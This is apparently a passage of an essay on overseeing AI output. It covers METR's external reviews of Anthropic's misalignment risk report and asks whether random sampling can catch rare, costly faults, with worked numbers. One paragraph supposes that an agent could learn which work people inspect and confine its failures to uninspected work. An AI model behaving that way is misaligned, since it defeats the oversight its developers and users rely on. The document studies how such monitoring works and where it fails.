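In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed, from outside the company, the danger that models would pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its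 methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

If catastrophe is unlikely because the models aren't capable enough to cause one, the lack of one so far is poor evidence that anybody is checking AI output well. This reason for thinking the risk low also weakens as models become more capable, and monitoring and review then have to provide more of the protection.

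Readers have to take some of this on trust. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, in what they call a fairly lightweight review, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning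 threshold.

A reader of these reviews is in a similar position to a programmer whose AI reviewer reports "no problems found" without showing its work. METR has at least disagreed with Anthropic in public, which makes its agreement more believable. But outside evaluators also have limited time and, like the company's staff, can't read millions of transcripts.

### Is a random sample enough?

Perhaps people need to read only a random sample, as long as they read it carefully. Factories inspect products this way, and the method also suits AI output. The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so a sample of 1,000 is roughly as informative for a million outputs as for 100,000. Reviewers with a small sample can also take their time. By the earlier arithmetic, 1,000 reviews at a 60 per cent catch rate provide as strong a training signal as about 15,000 at 14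 per cent.

Random selection also helps if an agent can learn which work people tend to inspect. Mitchell and colleagues worry that such an agent could confine its failures to work nobody inspects. It can't do that if every output is equally likely to be chosen for inspection.

Sampling works best for common faults, such as a misunderstanding that an agent repeats in hundreds of programs. It fails for rare, severe ones. Suppose a company's agents produce a million outputs a year. One in 100 has an ordinary fault that costs $100, and one in 100,000 has a disastrous fault that costs $1 million.

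| | Ordinary faults | Disastrous faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a year | 10,000 | 10 |
| Total cost | 1 million dollars | 10 million dollars |
| Expected number in a random sample of 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

The sample will give a fair estimate of the ordinary faults, but it has a 1 per cent chance of including a disastrous one. The company could correctly report that about 99 per cent of its output is sound without knowing what causes most of its losses. It would need to sample about 300,000 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one disastrous fault. If reviewers recognised only 60 per cent of such faults, they would need to read about 500,000 outputs to have the same chance of catching one.

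Anthropic's security incidents were rare. If the first three had each appeared in a different one of the 141,000 transcripts, and nowhere else, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including at least one. Reviewers would have had to read about 89,000 transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

Bodkin and colleagues accept that when failures are uncommon, auditors must look for signs of risk instead of sampling at random. At this scale, software has to search all the output, and that software has the weaknesses of AI reviewers. Even a perfect search may come too late, because a reviewer who learns the following week that a database was deleted can't restore it.

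Such faults may be easier to prevent than to find. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet during a test that was supposed to be sealed off. Someone who checked the connection before the tests began could have prevented all four incidents without reading any transcripts.
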